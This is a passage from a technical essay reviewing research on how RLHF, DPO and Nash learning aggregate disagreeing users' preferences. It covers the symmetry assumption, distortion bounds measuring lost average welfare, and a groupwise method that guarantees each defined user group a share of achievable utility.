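They also compared the sign estimator with an expectation-maximisation (EM) method that sorts users into groups and fits a reward to each group. Unlike the sign estimator, this method used a record of which five comparisons came from each user. With two groups it did better than standard training, but its performance got worse with three or five groups, and the sign estimator beat it in every case. Records of who answered what could still be useful, because five answers give little information about a person's position on 2,880 features, and this method assigned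 each person wholly to one group.

Aouad and colleagues did not impose symmetry on the personas, so the experiment suggests that the method tolerates some asymmetry. It doesn't show how much, because the remaining 41° could come from asymmetry, imperfect optimisation or a lack of data. With these numbers of features and comparisons, $(d/n)^{1/3}$ is about 0.24 radians, or 14°, before any constant factor. Giving every persona with vector $\theta$ a mirror image with vector $2\bar\theta-\theta$ would help separate the causes. The average would stay the same and symmetry would hold exactly, so any remaining error would have another cause.

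The personas may also disagree less than people do. Two randomly chosen personas differed by about 10 percentage points, on average, in their probability of choosing a given response, and a single language model produced all the probabilities. According to the lay summary of the version published at ICML 2026, the method also predicted preferences more accurately than the standard one on real human-feedback datasets. If this means predicting individual choices, it is weak evidence about average reward, because the classification loss trains the model to predict choices correctly. A model that always predicted the choice of a mild majority over that of a minority with strong preferences would score well on such a test.

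### When the majority is wrong

The divided population, in which 70% of users prefer B by 1 and 30% prefer A by 3, is asymmetric: the majority's reward difference is 1.2 above the average and the minority's is 2.8 below it. B wins most comparisons despite having a lower average reward, so the sign estimator ranks B first, as DPO does, and more data makes this outcome more certain. The estimator also ranks medium-length summaries first in the earlier example, although they have the lowest average reward.

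In effect, the sign estimator follows the median preference (after adding the random noise in each choice), and symmetry guarantees that the median and the mean favour the same response. In the divided population, the median user belongs to the majority, and the strength of the minority's preference doesn't matter.

A developer can sometimes use anonymous data to rule out symmetry. If majorities prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, $y_2$ to $y_3$ and $y_3$ to $y_1$, no ranking by average reward can match all three, so symmetry must fail. The learned ranking must also contradict at least one majority, and the sampling distribution again influences which one. But the absence of cycles proves little, since the divided population has no cycle and produces the same data as the uniform one.

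Symmetry matters most when annotators are almost evenly split. If the strength of each annotator's preferences has a known limit, a large enough majority will favor the better option whether or not preferences are symmetric. Gölz and colleagues avoid the symmetry assumption by guaranteeing a share of the achievable utility instead of the correct order.

### Does an order determine a policy?

If symmetry holds and the sign estimator works perfectly, then for linear rewards the developer lacks only the length of $\bar\theta$. Not knowing this length has the same effect as not knowing $\beta$. Kallus (2025) points out in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* that this ambiguity disappears if the developer limits the KL divergence from the reference policy instead of specifying $\beta$. Rescaling the reward then does not change the resulting policy, because the developer adjusts $\beta$ until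 the policy reaches the allowed divergence.

A ranking alone is much less informative. The next table shows two sets of average rewards that put three responses in the same order. The reference policy makes the responses equally likely, and both target policies have a KL divergence of 0.206 from it.

| | Worst | Middle | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward, middle close to best | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
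| Target probability (β = 0.50) | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Average reward, middle close to worst | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Target probability (β = 0.73) | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

Aouad and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that the order alone is enough when $\beta$ is zero, since the policy then always gives the best response. They also show that if the reference policy already ranks responses by average reward, the trained policies will too. That second case is not much help, because a developer usually trains a model to correct errors in the reference policy's ranking.

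The problem gets worse with several prompts, since a ranking within each prompt doesn't show which prompts matter more. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm can always find the best feasible model from records of which response won, even when all the preferences come from one person. In their example, one model fixes a dangerous medical error and another improves the style of two other answers. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, although the medical fix is worth far more. Training does make such trade-offs. In a DPO run they tracked, 27 of 100 validation examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

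The sign estimator's classification loss is the same for any increasing transformation of a score, so the size of a neural network's score differences has no reliable meaning. A developer who uses these scores in reinforcement learning with a fixed $\beta$ treats arbitrary differences as real ones. The loss can't simply replace cross-entropy in DPO either. $\beta$ only rescales the induced reward, so the exact loss doesn't depend on it, and the smoothed loss keeps falling as the policy favors each majority's choice more strongly.

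One solution is to use a policy that depends only on the order of the rewards. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score. With $n=2$, both sets of rewards in the table give probabilities of 0.11, 0.33 and 0.56. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves that the KL divergence of this policy from the reference is at most $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$. *InfAlign* (2024) instead replaces the reward with a calibrated score between 0 and 1 that reflects a response's rank among the reference policy's own outputs. Any increasing transformation of the reward leaves this score unchanged, so a KL-regularised policy trained on it is well defined. However, both approaches give up the original target, because they favour a response for its rank regardless of how much better it is.

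The other solution is to assume more about the annotators. Kallus assumes that a pair's win rate is an unknown increasing function of its average reward difference. A higher win rate then always means a larger difference, so the win rates can be used to rank these differences as well as the responses themselves. The difference between $y_1$ and $y_3$ must also equal the difference between $y_1$ and $y_2$ plus the difference between $y_2$ and $y_3$. With a rich enough set of responses, these constraints determine the average reward up to a positive factor and a constant for each prompt, without requiring linear features. But this assumption is stronger than symmetry, because it requires people to disagree to the same degree about every pair. That is unlikely when some responses are bland and others take sides.

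### How plausible is symmetry?

Symmetry holds if preferences follow a normal distribution, which may be a fair description of tastes that vary around a common middle, such as how formal an answer should be. Symmetry is harder to defend when the population consists of a few distinct groups, since every group then needs an equally large mirror image on the other side of the average. Two groups of unequal size that disagree can never satisfy this. Symmetry also probably fails for offensive or dangerous answers, because they may help most users a little while harming a few a lot.

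An extreme version of this pattern did not generally arise in the four datasets that Wojtowicz and colleagues analysed. This is mildly reassuring, but they measured welfare loss, and less extreme asymmetry can still reverse a close ranking.

Whitfill and Slocum's data come closest to directly measuring how strongly people feel about model responses. Five labelers stated how much they would pay to replace one response with another, for over 25,000 pairs. After Whitfill and Slocum adjusted for differences in scale between labelers, the pooled amounts had a single peak and thinner tails than a logistic distribution. Thin tails limit how much damage a few very strong preferences can do. But symmetry concerns how different people value the same pair, and this distribution pools many pairs and only five people. The adjustment also removes differences in how strongly labelers feel overall, which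 could cause asymmetry.

A proper test of the assumption would need several people's reward differences on the same pairs. A developer who had such data for every pair could average the differences directly and would not need the sign estimator. A small pilot study could still be worthwhile because it would show whether the assumption is reasonable for a much larger anonymous dataset.

Recording how long each choice takes could make the assumption unnecessary. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence for one option accumulates noisily until it reaches a threshold. Evidence accumulates faster when the preference is stronger, so people who care more decide sooner. If we ignore the times, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. In the divided population, the model implies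 that votes for A arrive about 20% faster than votes for B, because they come disproportionately from the minority with the strong preference. In the uniform population, both kinds of vote take equally long on average. We can therefore use response times to distinguish the two populations, which we couldn't do from the choices alone.

Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each response time such that the weighted average of choices (+1 for one option, −1 for the other) equals the average preference, whatever its distribution. This works even if each person is anonymous and answers only once. The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold, which it estimates from the response times. If thresholds differed, a cautious annotator who takes longer to decide would look like one with weaker preferences. Echenique and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and on real choices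 between earlier and later payments. Judging two long answers from a language model takes a lot of reading, so differences in reading speed could easily hide the differences in decision time that the method needs.

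## Worst-case guarantees on average user welfare

Gölz and colleagues study the share of the achievable average utility that a method can guarantee, whether or not disagreement is symmetric. Nash learning, which trains a policy that no other permitted policy beats on average, guarantees the largest share possible with anonymous comparisons. DPO can achieve a far smaller share, although its worst cases require a large mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy.

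### What distortion measures

With utilities between 0 and 1 and choice probabilities of $\sigma(\eta(u(y)-u(y')))$, the choice sharpness $\eta$ is the largest reward difference that any user can have. Write $\bar u(y)$ for the average utility of a response across users, and $\bar u(\pi)$ for the average utility of the responses that a policy produces. The analysis takes one prompt at a time. If a method $f$ returns the policy $\pi_f$ from unlimited data, its distortion is

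$$\mathrm{dist}(f)=\sup\;\frac{\max\{\bar u(\pi):\ \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\tau\}}{\bar u(\pi_f)},$$

where the supremum covers every population, every reference policy and every KL limit $\tau$. The policy in the numerator is the target policy from earlier, with $\beta$ chosen so that it uses up the KL limit.

Gölz and colleagues fix the limit on distance from the reference policy before they compare policies. If they instead compared each learned policy only with policies no farther from the reference than it is, a method that always returned the reference policy would have a perfect distortion of 1, because it would be compared only with itself.

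### Straight lines around the logistic function

The logistic function prevents us from reading average utility off win rates, but it can't depart very far from a straight line when utilities lie between 0 and 1. Take one user and let $d=u(y)-u(y')$. At $d=0$, the curve $\sigma(\eta d)$ has slope $\eta/4$, the steepest it ever gets. The straight line from its value at $d=0$ to its value at $d=1$ has the smaller slope $c=\sigma(\eta)-\frac12$. For positive $d$, the curve lies below the steep line and above the shallow one, and for negative $d$ it lies the other way round. It follows that

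$$\sigma(\eta d)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\tfrac{\eta}{4}\,u(y)-c\,u(y').$$

When $d$ is positive, the steep line gives the upper bound $\frac\eta4 u(y)-\frac\eta4 u(y')$. Replacing the second $\frac\eta4$ with the smaller $c$ doesn't lower this bound, because $u(y')\ge 0$. When $d$ is negative, the shallow line gives the upper bound $c\,u(y)-c\,u(y')$, and replacing the first $c$ with $\frac\eta4$ doesn't lower it, because $u(y)\ge 0$. Both cases therefore give the upper bound $\frac\eta4 u(y)-c\,u(y')$.

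The right-hand side is linear in the utilities, so averaging over users does no damage to it:

$$p(y\succ y')-\tfrac12\;\le\;\tfrac{\eta}{4}\,\bar u(y)-c\,\bar u(y'),$$

where $p(y\succ y')$ is the win rate. Gölz and colleagues call this the linearisation lemma. Exchanging $y$ and $y'$ gives a matching lower bound.

The lemma turns a win rate into a statement about welfare. If $y$ wins at least half of its comparisons with $y'$, the left-hand side is at least zero, so $\bar u(y')$ is at most $K$ times $\bar u(y)$, where $K$ is the ratio of the two slopes:

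$$K(\eta)=\frac{\eta/4}{\sigma(\eta)-\frac12}=\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}.$$

A majority can prefer the response that is worse on average, but that response can't be worse by more than a factor of $K$.

### No method can guarantee more

With one comparison per user, no method has a distortion below $K(\eta)$ when there are many responses. The proof uses a small minority that cares intensely about one response. Suppose $\eta=4.6$ and 2.3% of users give response $a$ a utility of 1 and every other response 0. The other 97.7% give $a$ a utility of 0 and every other response 0.01. The minority picks $a$ over any alternative 99% of the time, and the majority picks the alternative 51.1% of the time. These effects cancel, so $a$ ties with every alternative. The alternatives also tie with each other, because every user gives them the same utility.

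The average utility of $a$ is 0.023, which is 2.35 times the 0.0098 of every other response. Whichever response is $a$, each response wins every comparison with probability 1/2, so the comparisons don't reveal which one it is. Given 100 responses, any method must choose at least one of them with probability 1% or less. If that one is $a$, the best achievable average utility is 2.3 times the method's. With only two responses, the same population gives a ratio of 1.4. The ratio approaches $K(\eta)$ as the number of responses grows and the majority's utility shrinks towards zero.

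The size of the loss comes from the difference between two slopes of the logistic function. The majority's weak preferences fall on the steepest part, where the win rate changes by $\eta/4$ per unit of utility. The minority's preference is a full unit of utility, which extends into the flat part of the function and so changes the win rate by only $c$.

When each user answers several questions, a method could in principle use the correlations between a user's answers to find $a$. Gölz and colleagues show that the limit still applies to any method that gives at most an equal share of the probability to a response that loses to every other response. DPO and Nash learning both have this property.

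### Why Nash learning reaches the limit

Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) in 2024. NLHF treats training as a game in which two players each choose a policy within the KL limit. The first player's payoff is the probability that users prefer its response to the second player's, minus one half. The goal of training is an equilibrium policy, whose responses users prefer with probability at least one half to those of any other policy within the limit.

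Such a policy always exists. The payoff is linear in each player's policy and the permitted policies form a closed convex set, so von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. The game is also symmetric, so any share one player can guarantee, the other can too, and neither can guarantee more than an even split.

The proof of the guarantee takes two lines. Let $\pi_N$ be the Nash policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{best}}$ the permitted policy with the highest average utility. Since $\pi_{\mathrm{best}}$ is one of the rivals that $\pi_N$ must hold to a draw,

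$$0\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_N,\;y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{best}}}\big[p(y\succ y')-\tfrac12\big]\;\le\;\tfrac\eta4\,\bar u(\pi_N)-c\,\bar u(\pi_{\mathrm{best}}).$$

Rearranging gives $\bar u(\pi_{\mathrm{best}})\le K(\eta)\,\bar u(\pi_N)$, which matches the limit exactly. The developer can run the method without knowing $\pi_{\mathrm{best}}$ or $\eta$.

| Choice sharpness η | How often a user picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Guaranteed share of achievable utility |
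|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 76% |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.35 | 43% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 20% |

Gölz and colleagues suggest 4.6 as a plausible value of $\eta$ and consider the resulting guarantee quite reasonable for a worst case. For large $\eta$, the distortion is about $\eta/2$.

Without a KL limit, the Nash policy is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery. Halpern and colleagues explain that if one response beats every other head to head, the policy always returns it. If majority preferences form a cycle, the policy randomises. For example, with three responses where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same margin, it returns each with probability one third.

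The policy depends on the win rates but not on how often the developer samples each pair. In the earlier example with two equally common user types, the Borda winner changed with the share of $y_3$ in the sample. Nash learning without a KL limit returns $y_2$, the best response on average, however the developer samples, because $y_2$ narrowly beats both others. Exact duplicates don't disturb a maximal lottery either, though Halpern and colleagues warn that near-duplicates can, however close they are to the original.

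Developers usually penalise divergence from the reference instead of limiting it, and the guarantee still holds. In the penalised game, the penalty on each player depends on its own policy's divergence. Gölz and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is also an equilibrium of the game whose KL limit equals that policy's divergence. It therefore delivers at least $1/K(\eta)$ of the utility of any policy that is no further from the reference. The guarantee does not establish that the penalty was a sensible size, because a very heavy penalty keeps the policy close to the reference and the guarantee then compares it only with policies that are at least as close.

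The proof also covers imperfect training. If no permitted rival beats the trained policy by more than $\delta$ in win rate, the first inequality starts from $-\delta$ instead of 0, and the guaranteed utility falls by at most $4\delta/\eta$. When $\eta=4.6$ and $\delta$ is two percentage points, this reduction is at most 0.017.

### Reward-based training without a KL limit

As the KL penalty vanishes, DPO and ordinary RLHF put all their probability on the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues apply the lemma twice to prove that the Borda winner's distortion is at most $K(\eta)^2$, which is on the order of $\eta^2$.

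Let $\hat y$ be the Borda winner, $y^\circ$ the response with the highest average utility, and $\bar u(D)$ the average utility of the responses that the developer samples. Averaging the lemma over sampled alternatives gives

$$B(\hat y)-\tfrac12\le\tfrac\eta4\bar u(\hat y)-c\,\bar u(D),\qquad B(y^\circ)-\tfrac12\ge c\,\bar u(y^\circ)-\tfrac\eta4\bar u(D).$$

Borda counts average one half across the sample, so the winner $\hat y$ has a count of at least one half. By the first inequality, $\bar u(D)\le K\bar u(\hat y)$. The winner's count is also at least as high as that of $y^\circ$, and combining the two inequalities gives $\bar u(y^\circ)\le K\bar u(\hat y)+(K-1)\bar u(D)$. Substituting the bound on $\bar u(D)$ gives $\bar u(y^\circ)\le K^2\bar u(\hat y)$. Nash learning needs the lemma only once because it compares its policy directly with the best one, whereas Borda compares both responses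 with the sample.

Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which Borda does worse than Nash learning. Nearly all comparisons involve a response $b$. A response $c$ narrowly beats $b$, although $b$ is almost $K$ times as good. Another response, $a$, ties with $b$, although $a$ is better. Borda therefore picks $c$, and the two errors multiply. Their formula gives a ratio of 3.15 at $\eta=4.6$ and 8.0 at $\eta=10$, while the upper bounds $K^2$ are 5.5 and 25. In the same population, always returning $a$ is a Nash policy, because $a$ ties with $b$ and beats $c$. For large $\eta$, Borda's distortion is at least about $\eta$, twice that of Nash learning.

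The result also applies to public leaderboards. Chatbot Arena asks users to choose between answers from two anonymous language models and ranks the models by fitting a single Bradley-Terry reward to the votes. Gölz and colleagues point out that the top-ranked model could therefore be less useful to the average user than another model on the list, by a factor of about $\eta$ or more.

### An exponential loss when the best response is out of reach

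With a KL limit, the distortion of DPO and RLHF can grow exponentially in $\eta$. The proof uses three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, to which a large majority assigns utilities of $1/\eta$, 0 and 1. A small minority assigns 1 to $b$ and 0 to the others. The next table evaluates this example at two values of $\eta$, with the minority's share chosen to make DPO fail.

| | η = 4.6 | η = 10 |
|---|---|---|
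| Minority's share of users | 5% | 0.02% |
| Average utility of *a* | 0.207 | 0.100 |
| Average utility of *b* | 0.050 | 0.0002 |
| How often *a* beats *c* | 5.0% | 0.0223% |
| How often *b* beats *c* | 5.9% | 0.0245% |
| How often *a* beats *b* | 70% | 73% |
| Average utility of *a* divided by that of *b* | 4.1 | 500 |
| Distortion of Nash learning, at most | 2.35 | 5.0 |

Both $a$ and $b$ nearly always lose to $c$. The majority prefers $a$ to $b$, but this preference barely affects their comparisons with $c$, which lie on the flat end of the logistic function. At $\eta=4.6$, a member of the majority picks $a$ over $c$ 2.7% of the time and $b$ over $c$ 1.0% of the time. A member of the minority picks $b$ over $c$ 99% of the time, so a few such people are enough to put $b$ ahead of $a$. As $\eta$ grows, the minority needed for this shrinks like $e^{-\eta}$, while the average utility of $a$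 falls only like $1/\eta$.

Comparisons between $a$ and $b$ would correct the mistake, since $a$ wins about 70% of them. But if $c$ dominates the sample, those comparisons barely affect the fitted reward. DPO ranks $b$ above $a$ only if the developer samples $c$ more than 45 times as often as either $a$ or $b$ at $\eta=4.6$, and about 21,000 times as often at $\eta=10$. A dataset with many copies of $c$ would have the same effect.

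None of this would matter if the policy could return $c$, which has both the highest fitted reward and the highest average utility. It can't, because the reference policy splits nearly all its probability evenly between $a$ and $b$ and almost never produces $c$. Moving all the probability from an even split to one response gives a divergence of $\log 2\approx0.69$, so a limit of that size lets the policy always return $a$ or always return $b$, but not put much probability on $c$. The best policy then chooses $a$ and DPO chooses $b$.

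At $\eta=4.6$, DPO's fitted rewards place $b$ only 0.17 above $a$, but $c$ 2.8 above $b$. A penalty light enough to favour $b$ over $a$ by 99 to 1 therefore also multiplies the odds of $c$ against $b$ by about $e^{75}$. To keep the trained policy's probability of $c$ below 1%, the reference policy must give $c$ a probability below about $10^{-35}$, even though $c$ makes up nearly all the comparison data.

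### When the comparisons come from the reference policy

Developers often sample the responses for comparison from the reference policy itself, which avoids this mismatch. Gölz and colleagues left open how large the distortion of RLHF is in this case. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues determined how fast it grows for a version of RLHF that clips the learned rewards. Let $B$ be an upper bound on the log ratio between a response's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the reference policy. In what they call a representative regime of KL regularisation, the distortion is of order $\eta B$, up to logarithmic factors. If the two distributions match, it is of order $\eta$, the best possible rate.

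So the exponential loss comes from the mismatch, not from reward modelling as such. Under this bound, distortion can be exponential in $\eta$ only if the log ratio is also roughly exponential in $\eta$, which is why the example above needs such extremely small probabilities. The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that RLHF does not usually break down just because users disagree, and that the loss from a mismatch is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

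I find this convincing for comparisons drawn from the reference policy, but less so for DPO on a public dataset of other models' responses. Log ratios add up over tokens. If the model that wrote a 500-token response gives each token, on average, 1.2 times the probability that the reference policy does, the log ratio for the whole response is about 91. Counting different wordings of the same answer as one response would probably reduce this a lot, but $B$ isn't necessarily small just because two models write similarly.

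Even with equal rates, the two methods aren't equally good. When the distributions match, the lower bound for ordinary RLHF is still about $\eta$, compared with about $\eta/2$ for Nash learning. This factor of two is a much weaker reason to change training methods than an exponential gap.

### Correlated pairs

So far, the developer has drawn the two responses in each comparison independently. If the choice of one response affects the choice of the other, as it does when a leaderboard matches models of similar rank, the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit for any value of $\eta$.

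Gölz and colleagues prove this with a sequence of responses, each of which narrowly beats the previous one but has a lower average utility. Three equally common types of user all start with a utility of one third. At every step, utility drops to zero for the type that likes the current response most, and rises for the other two types just enough for them to outvote it. The first steps at $\eta=10$ are as follows.

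| | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ | $a_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for type 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| Utility for type 2 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Utility for type 3 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.333 | 0.315 | 0.285 | 0.246 |
| Win rate against the previous response | – | 0.545 | 0.584 | 0.626 |

If annotators almost always compare neighbouring responses, the fitted reward rises along the chain. This reward implies that $a_4$ beats $a_1$ 74% of the time, but $a_4$ wins only 39% of those comparisons. With a long enough chain, the average utility of the last response is as close to zero as we like, and RLHF still ranks that response first.

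The guarantee for Nash learning still holds here as long as every pair has some chance of being sampled, because the method uses the true win rate of $a_4$ against $a_1$ and doesn't infer it from the intermediate comparisons. With little data on that pair, though, a preference model would have to estimate the win rate, and might well do so from those intermediate comparisons.

### How much data the guarantee needs

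Let $n$ be the number of users, $d$ the number of comparisons from each, $m$ the number of responses, and $\mu_{\min}$ the sampling probability of the rarest response. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves an expected average utility of at least

$$\frac{\bar u(\pi_{\mathrm{best}})}{K(\eta)}-O\!\left(\frac1\eta\sqrt{\frac{\log(mn)}{n\,\min\{1,\,d\mu_{\min}^2\}}}+\frac{\log(mn)}{n\,\eta\,\mu_{\min}^2}\right).$$

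The square of $\mu_{\min}$ appears because the method requires the win rate of every pair, and only about $\mu_{\min}^2$ of the comparisons are between the two rarest responses. For the Borda winner, $K(\eta)^2$ replaces $K(\eta)$, $\eta^2$ replaces $\eta$ in the error terms, and the second error term is multiplied by $m$.

Suppose the developer samples 100 responses to one prompt equally often and collects one comparison from each of a million users. At $\eta=4.6$, the two error terms are about 0.09 and 0.04 before constant factors, on a scale where the best conceivable policy scores 1. This error is appreciable, and real datasets have at most a handful of comparisons per prompt. The bound assumes that the learner estimates each win rate separately. A language model generalises from similar prompts and responses, which could do much better, or worse if it generalises badly. Gölz and colleagues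 do not address this problem and report no experiments.

A preference model that covers all prompts also has to share parameters between them. The proof extends to an average over prompts because it requires only that the set of permitted policies be closed and convex. For the same reason, it works with other measures of distance from the reference policy, such as the $\chi^2$ divergence. But the policies that a neural network of fixed size can represent don't generally form a convex set, so an equilibrium may not exist.

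### How much the guarantee is worth

Nash learning doesn't solve the problem of the divided population, in which 70% of users prefer B by 1 and 30% prefer A by 3. B wins 52.6% of comparisons, so without a KL limit the Nash policy always returns B, as DPO does. With $\eta=3$ and each user's less preferred response at zero, the average utilities are 0.30 for A and 0.23 for B, a ratio of 1.29, which is within the guaranteed 1.66. If the minority prefers A by 30 and the majority prefers B by 1.11, the win rate stays the same but the ratio rises to 11.6. The guarantee still holds, because $\eta$ is now 30 and the distortion bound is 15, but this bound guarantees only 7% of the achievable utility.

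The developer can't tell from the comparisons which of these guarantees applies. A near-unanimous win rate shows that some users have strong preferences, so anonymous data can give a lower bound on $\eta$, but not an upper bound. The figure of 2.35 assumes that users pick their least favourite response over their favourite about 1% of the time, and checking this would require asking the same people repeated questions.

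Any guarantee also depends on there being noise in people's choices. In the older literature on voting, which assumes that each voter always picks the option with higher utility, even the best randomised rule has a distortion that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of options, and Borda's distortion is infinite. Annotators who think carefully and answer consistently raise $\eta$, which weakens the guarantee.

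DPO can also beat Nash learning. If all users share one reward function, DPO recovers the target policy exactly, but Nash learning generally doesn't, because it maximises the chance of winning, regardless of the size of the win. Suppose everyone rates a bad response 0, a fair one 0.3 and an excellent one 1, with $\eta=10$, and the reference policy produces them with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Fair and excellent responses both beat a bad one almost every time, so Nash learning makes both more likely. At a KL divergence of 0.26, its policy has an average utility of 0.136, while the best policy at the same divergence reaches 0.147 by concentrating on excellent responses. This 8% loss isn't large, but DPO would have avoided it. Worst-case ratios don't show which method does better on a real population, because that depends on how much people disagree.

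### Where zero lies

The choice of zero point for utility can change the distortion a great deal. Suppose the best policy has an average utility of 0.30 and the learned policy 0.15, a ratio of 2. If no user rates any response above 0.5, we can add 0.5 to every utility and keep them all at or below 1. This changes no comparison between responses, but the averages become 0.80 and 0.65, and the ratio drops to 1.23. If receiving no answer has a utility of 0.2 on the original scale, then the best policy leaves users 0.10 better off on average than no answer, and the learned policy leaves them 0.05 worse off.

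The linearisation lemma holds for any zero at or below each user's worst response, because its proof requires only that utilities are non-negative and never differ by more than 1. Setting the zero at the worst response gives the strictest version of the guarantee. The guarantee doesn't cover a higher zero, such as the value of no answer, so Nash learning isn't guaranteed to leave users better off than giving them no answer would.

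The difference between two average utilities doesn't have this problem, and the first step of the proof bounds it too. The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons with the best permitted policy. At $\eta=4.6$, this means its average utility is at most 0.20 lower, where 1 is the widest gap that any user sees between two responses. In the worst case, users lose a full point in 41% of the comparisons and gain 0.36 in the rest. The maximum average loss is 0.07 at $\eta=2$ and 0.32 at $\eta=10$, and it never reaches 0.5. The bound on the difference is stronger than the bound on the ratio when the best policy has high average utility. If that policy scores 0.9 at $\eta=4.6$, the ratio bound guarantees only 0.38, while the difference bound guarantees 0.70.

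Both versions get weaker if one of the responses is terrible. Suppose a user's ordinary answers span 4.6 units of reward and a dangerous answer lies 20 units below them. The scale must then cover 24.6 units, which raises the distortion bound from 2.35 to 12.3. A loss of 0.1 on the new scale would equal more than half the range of ordinary answers.

Average utility also doesn't show how the losses are distributed among users. If 51% of users give B a utility of 1 and A a utility of 0, and the other 49% do the reverse, Nash learning without a KL limit always returns B. This gives the highest possible average utility, 0.51, but 49% of users get a utility of 0.

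## Guarantees for separate groups of users

In the last example, Nash learning has a distortion of 1, the best possible value, for the whole population. But the distortion is infinite for the 49% who prefer A, taken as a group, and a developer who checks only the average will miss this.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) raised an early version of this objection, arguing that RLHF with a single reward follows the majority and can ignore a minority completely. Maximising the reward of the worst-off type would protect minorities, but it requires the types' rewards to share a zero point, which comparisons cannot determine. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, instead keep the average as the objective but take it within each group. Their method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), trains one policy that takes a user's group memberships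 as input. It guarantees every group the same share of achievable utility that Nash learning guarantees the population as a whole.

The developer defines the groups before training and must know which groups each user belongs to, both during training and after deployment. Each user still gives only one comparison. If the groups happened to match the two camps in the divided population, the policy could return B to the 70% and A to the 30%. Everyone would get their favourite, so it would no longer matter that comparisons don't measure how strongly the minority feels.

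### Training when groups overlap

The developer can run Nash learning on each group separately if no user belongs to two groups, but groups can overlap. A 50-year-old woman, for example, is in both the group of women and the group of people over 45. If separate training returns policy A for women and policy B for people over 45, the developer can give her only one of them, which may break the other group's guarantee. Treating every combination of memberships as its own group removes the overlap, but 20 groups can produce about a million combinations, most of them with hardly any data.

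GLHF instead trains all the groups together:

1. Give each group its own policy, initially the reference policy, and an equal weight.
2. When a user arrives, mix the policies of that user's groups according to their weights. The mixture is what the user would currently get.
3. Draw one response from the mixture and another uniformly from the remaining responses, and ask the user to choose. (A passive version draws both uniformly.)
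4. Score the two responses by how surprising the result was. If the mixture returns A three times as often as B, a win for A scores +0.25 for A and −0.75 for B, while a win for B scores +0.75 for B and −0.25 for A.
5. In each of the user's groups, move the group's policy towards the higher-scoring response, staying within the KL limit. Raise the group's weight if its policy had a positive average score, and lower it if the score was negative.
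6. Save the current policies and weights, then repeat with the next user. After training, answer each query with a randomly chosen saved version.

The mixture's average score is always zero, whichever response wins. So when one group gains weight in step 5, the user's other groups lose about as much, and the total stays nearly constant. If a group's policy kept beating the mixture among the group's members, the group's weight would eventually exceed the total, which is impossible. No group's policy can therefore beat the mixture by much. The updates also make each group's policy nearly as good as any fixed policy within the KL limit. So within every group, no such policy beats the final one by more than a small margin, and the proof for Nash learning then applies to each group.

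### What each group is guaranteed

Let $n$ be the number of users, $m$ the number of responses, $G$ the number of groups and $q_g$ the share of users in group $g$. Write $\varepsilon_g$ for the largest margin, wins minus losses, by which a fixed policy could beat the trained one within the group. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every group satisfies

$$\varepsilon_g=O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{(m-1)\big(1+\tau+\log(G/\delta)+\log\log n\big)}{n\,q_g}}\right),\qquad \bar u_g(\pi)\;\ge\;\frac{\bar u_g^*}{K(\eta)}-\frac{2\varepsilon_g}{\eta}.$$

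Here $\bar u_g(\pi)$ is the group's average utility under the trained policy, and $\bar u_g^*$ is the highest average utility it could get from any fixed policy within the KL limit. The factor $K(\eta)$ is the same as for Nash learning and equals 2.35 at $\eta=4.6$. Brodkey and colleagues prove that no method can give a group a better worst-case guarantee, because group membership may be unrelated to preferences.

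The number of users required grows slowly with the number of groups, but much faster as a group's share shrinks. With six groups, four responses, a KL limit of 0.5 and 95% confidence, the full formula, including constants, requires about 1.35 million users to bring $\varepsilon_g$ down to 0.1 for a group with a 14% share. Increasing the number of groups to 600 slightly less than doubles this requirement, while reducing the group's share to 1% multiplies it by about 14. The passive version replaces $m-1$ with $m(m-1)/2$, so with 100 responses it needs 50 times as much data.

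A guarantee that holds for every group may not hold for the whole population. Suppose three equally common kinds of user all value A at 1 and B at 0. One group contains the first and second kinds, and the other contains the second and third. A policy that returns A to the second kind and B to the others gives each group half of what is achievable, but gives the population only a third, because the second kind belongs to both groups. Including a group that contains everyone solves this problem.

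The guarantee also compares a group's results only with those of the best fixed policy for that group as a whole, so a named group can still contain a badly served minority. If the developer doesn't name a group that separates the 51% from the 49%, GLHF can't help the 49%.

### When a group's members agree

The worst-case factor allows any amount of disagreement within a group. Brodkey and colleagues prove a sharper bound for groups that mostly agree. Let $\bar u_g^{\max}$ be the average utility if every member received their own favourite response. Even the best fixed policy falls short of this by $\rho_g=\bar u_g^{\max}-\bar u_g^*$, either because members have different favourites or because the KL limit puts a favourite out of reach. The trained policy then satisfies

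$$\bar u_g^{\max}-\bar u_g(\pi)\;\le\;K(\eta)\,\rho_g+\frac{\varepsilon_g}{2\sigma(\eta)-1}.$$

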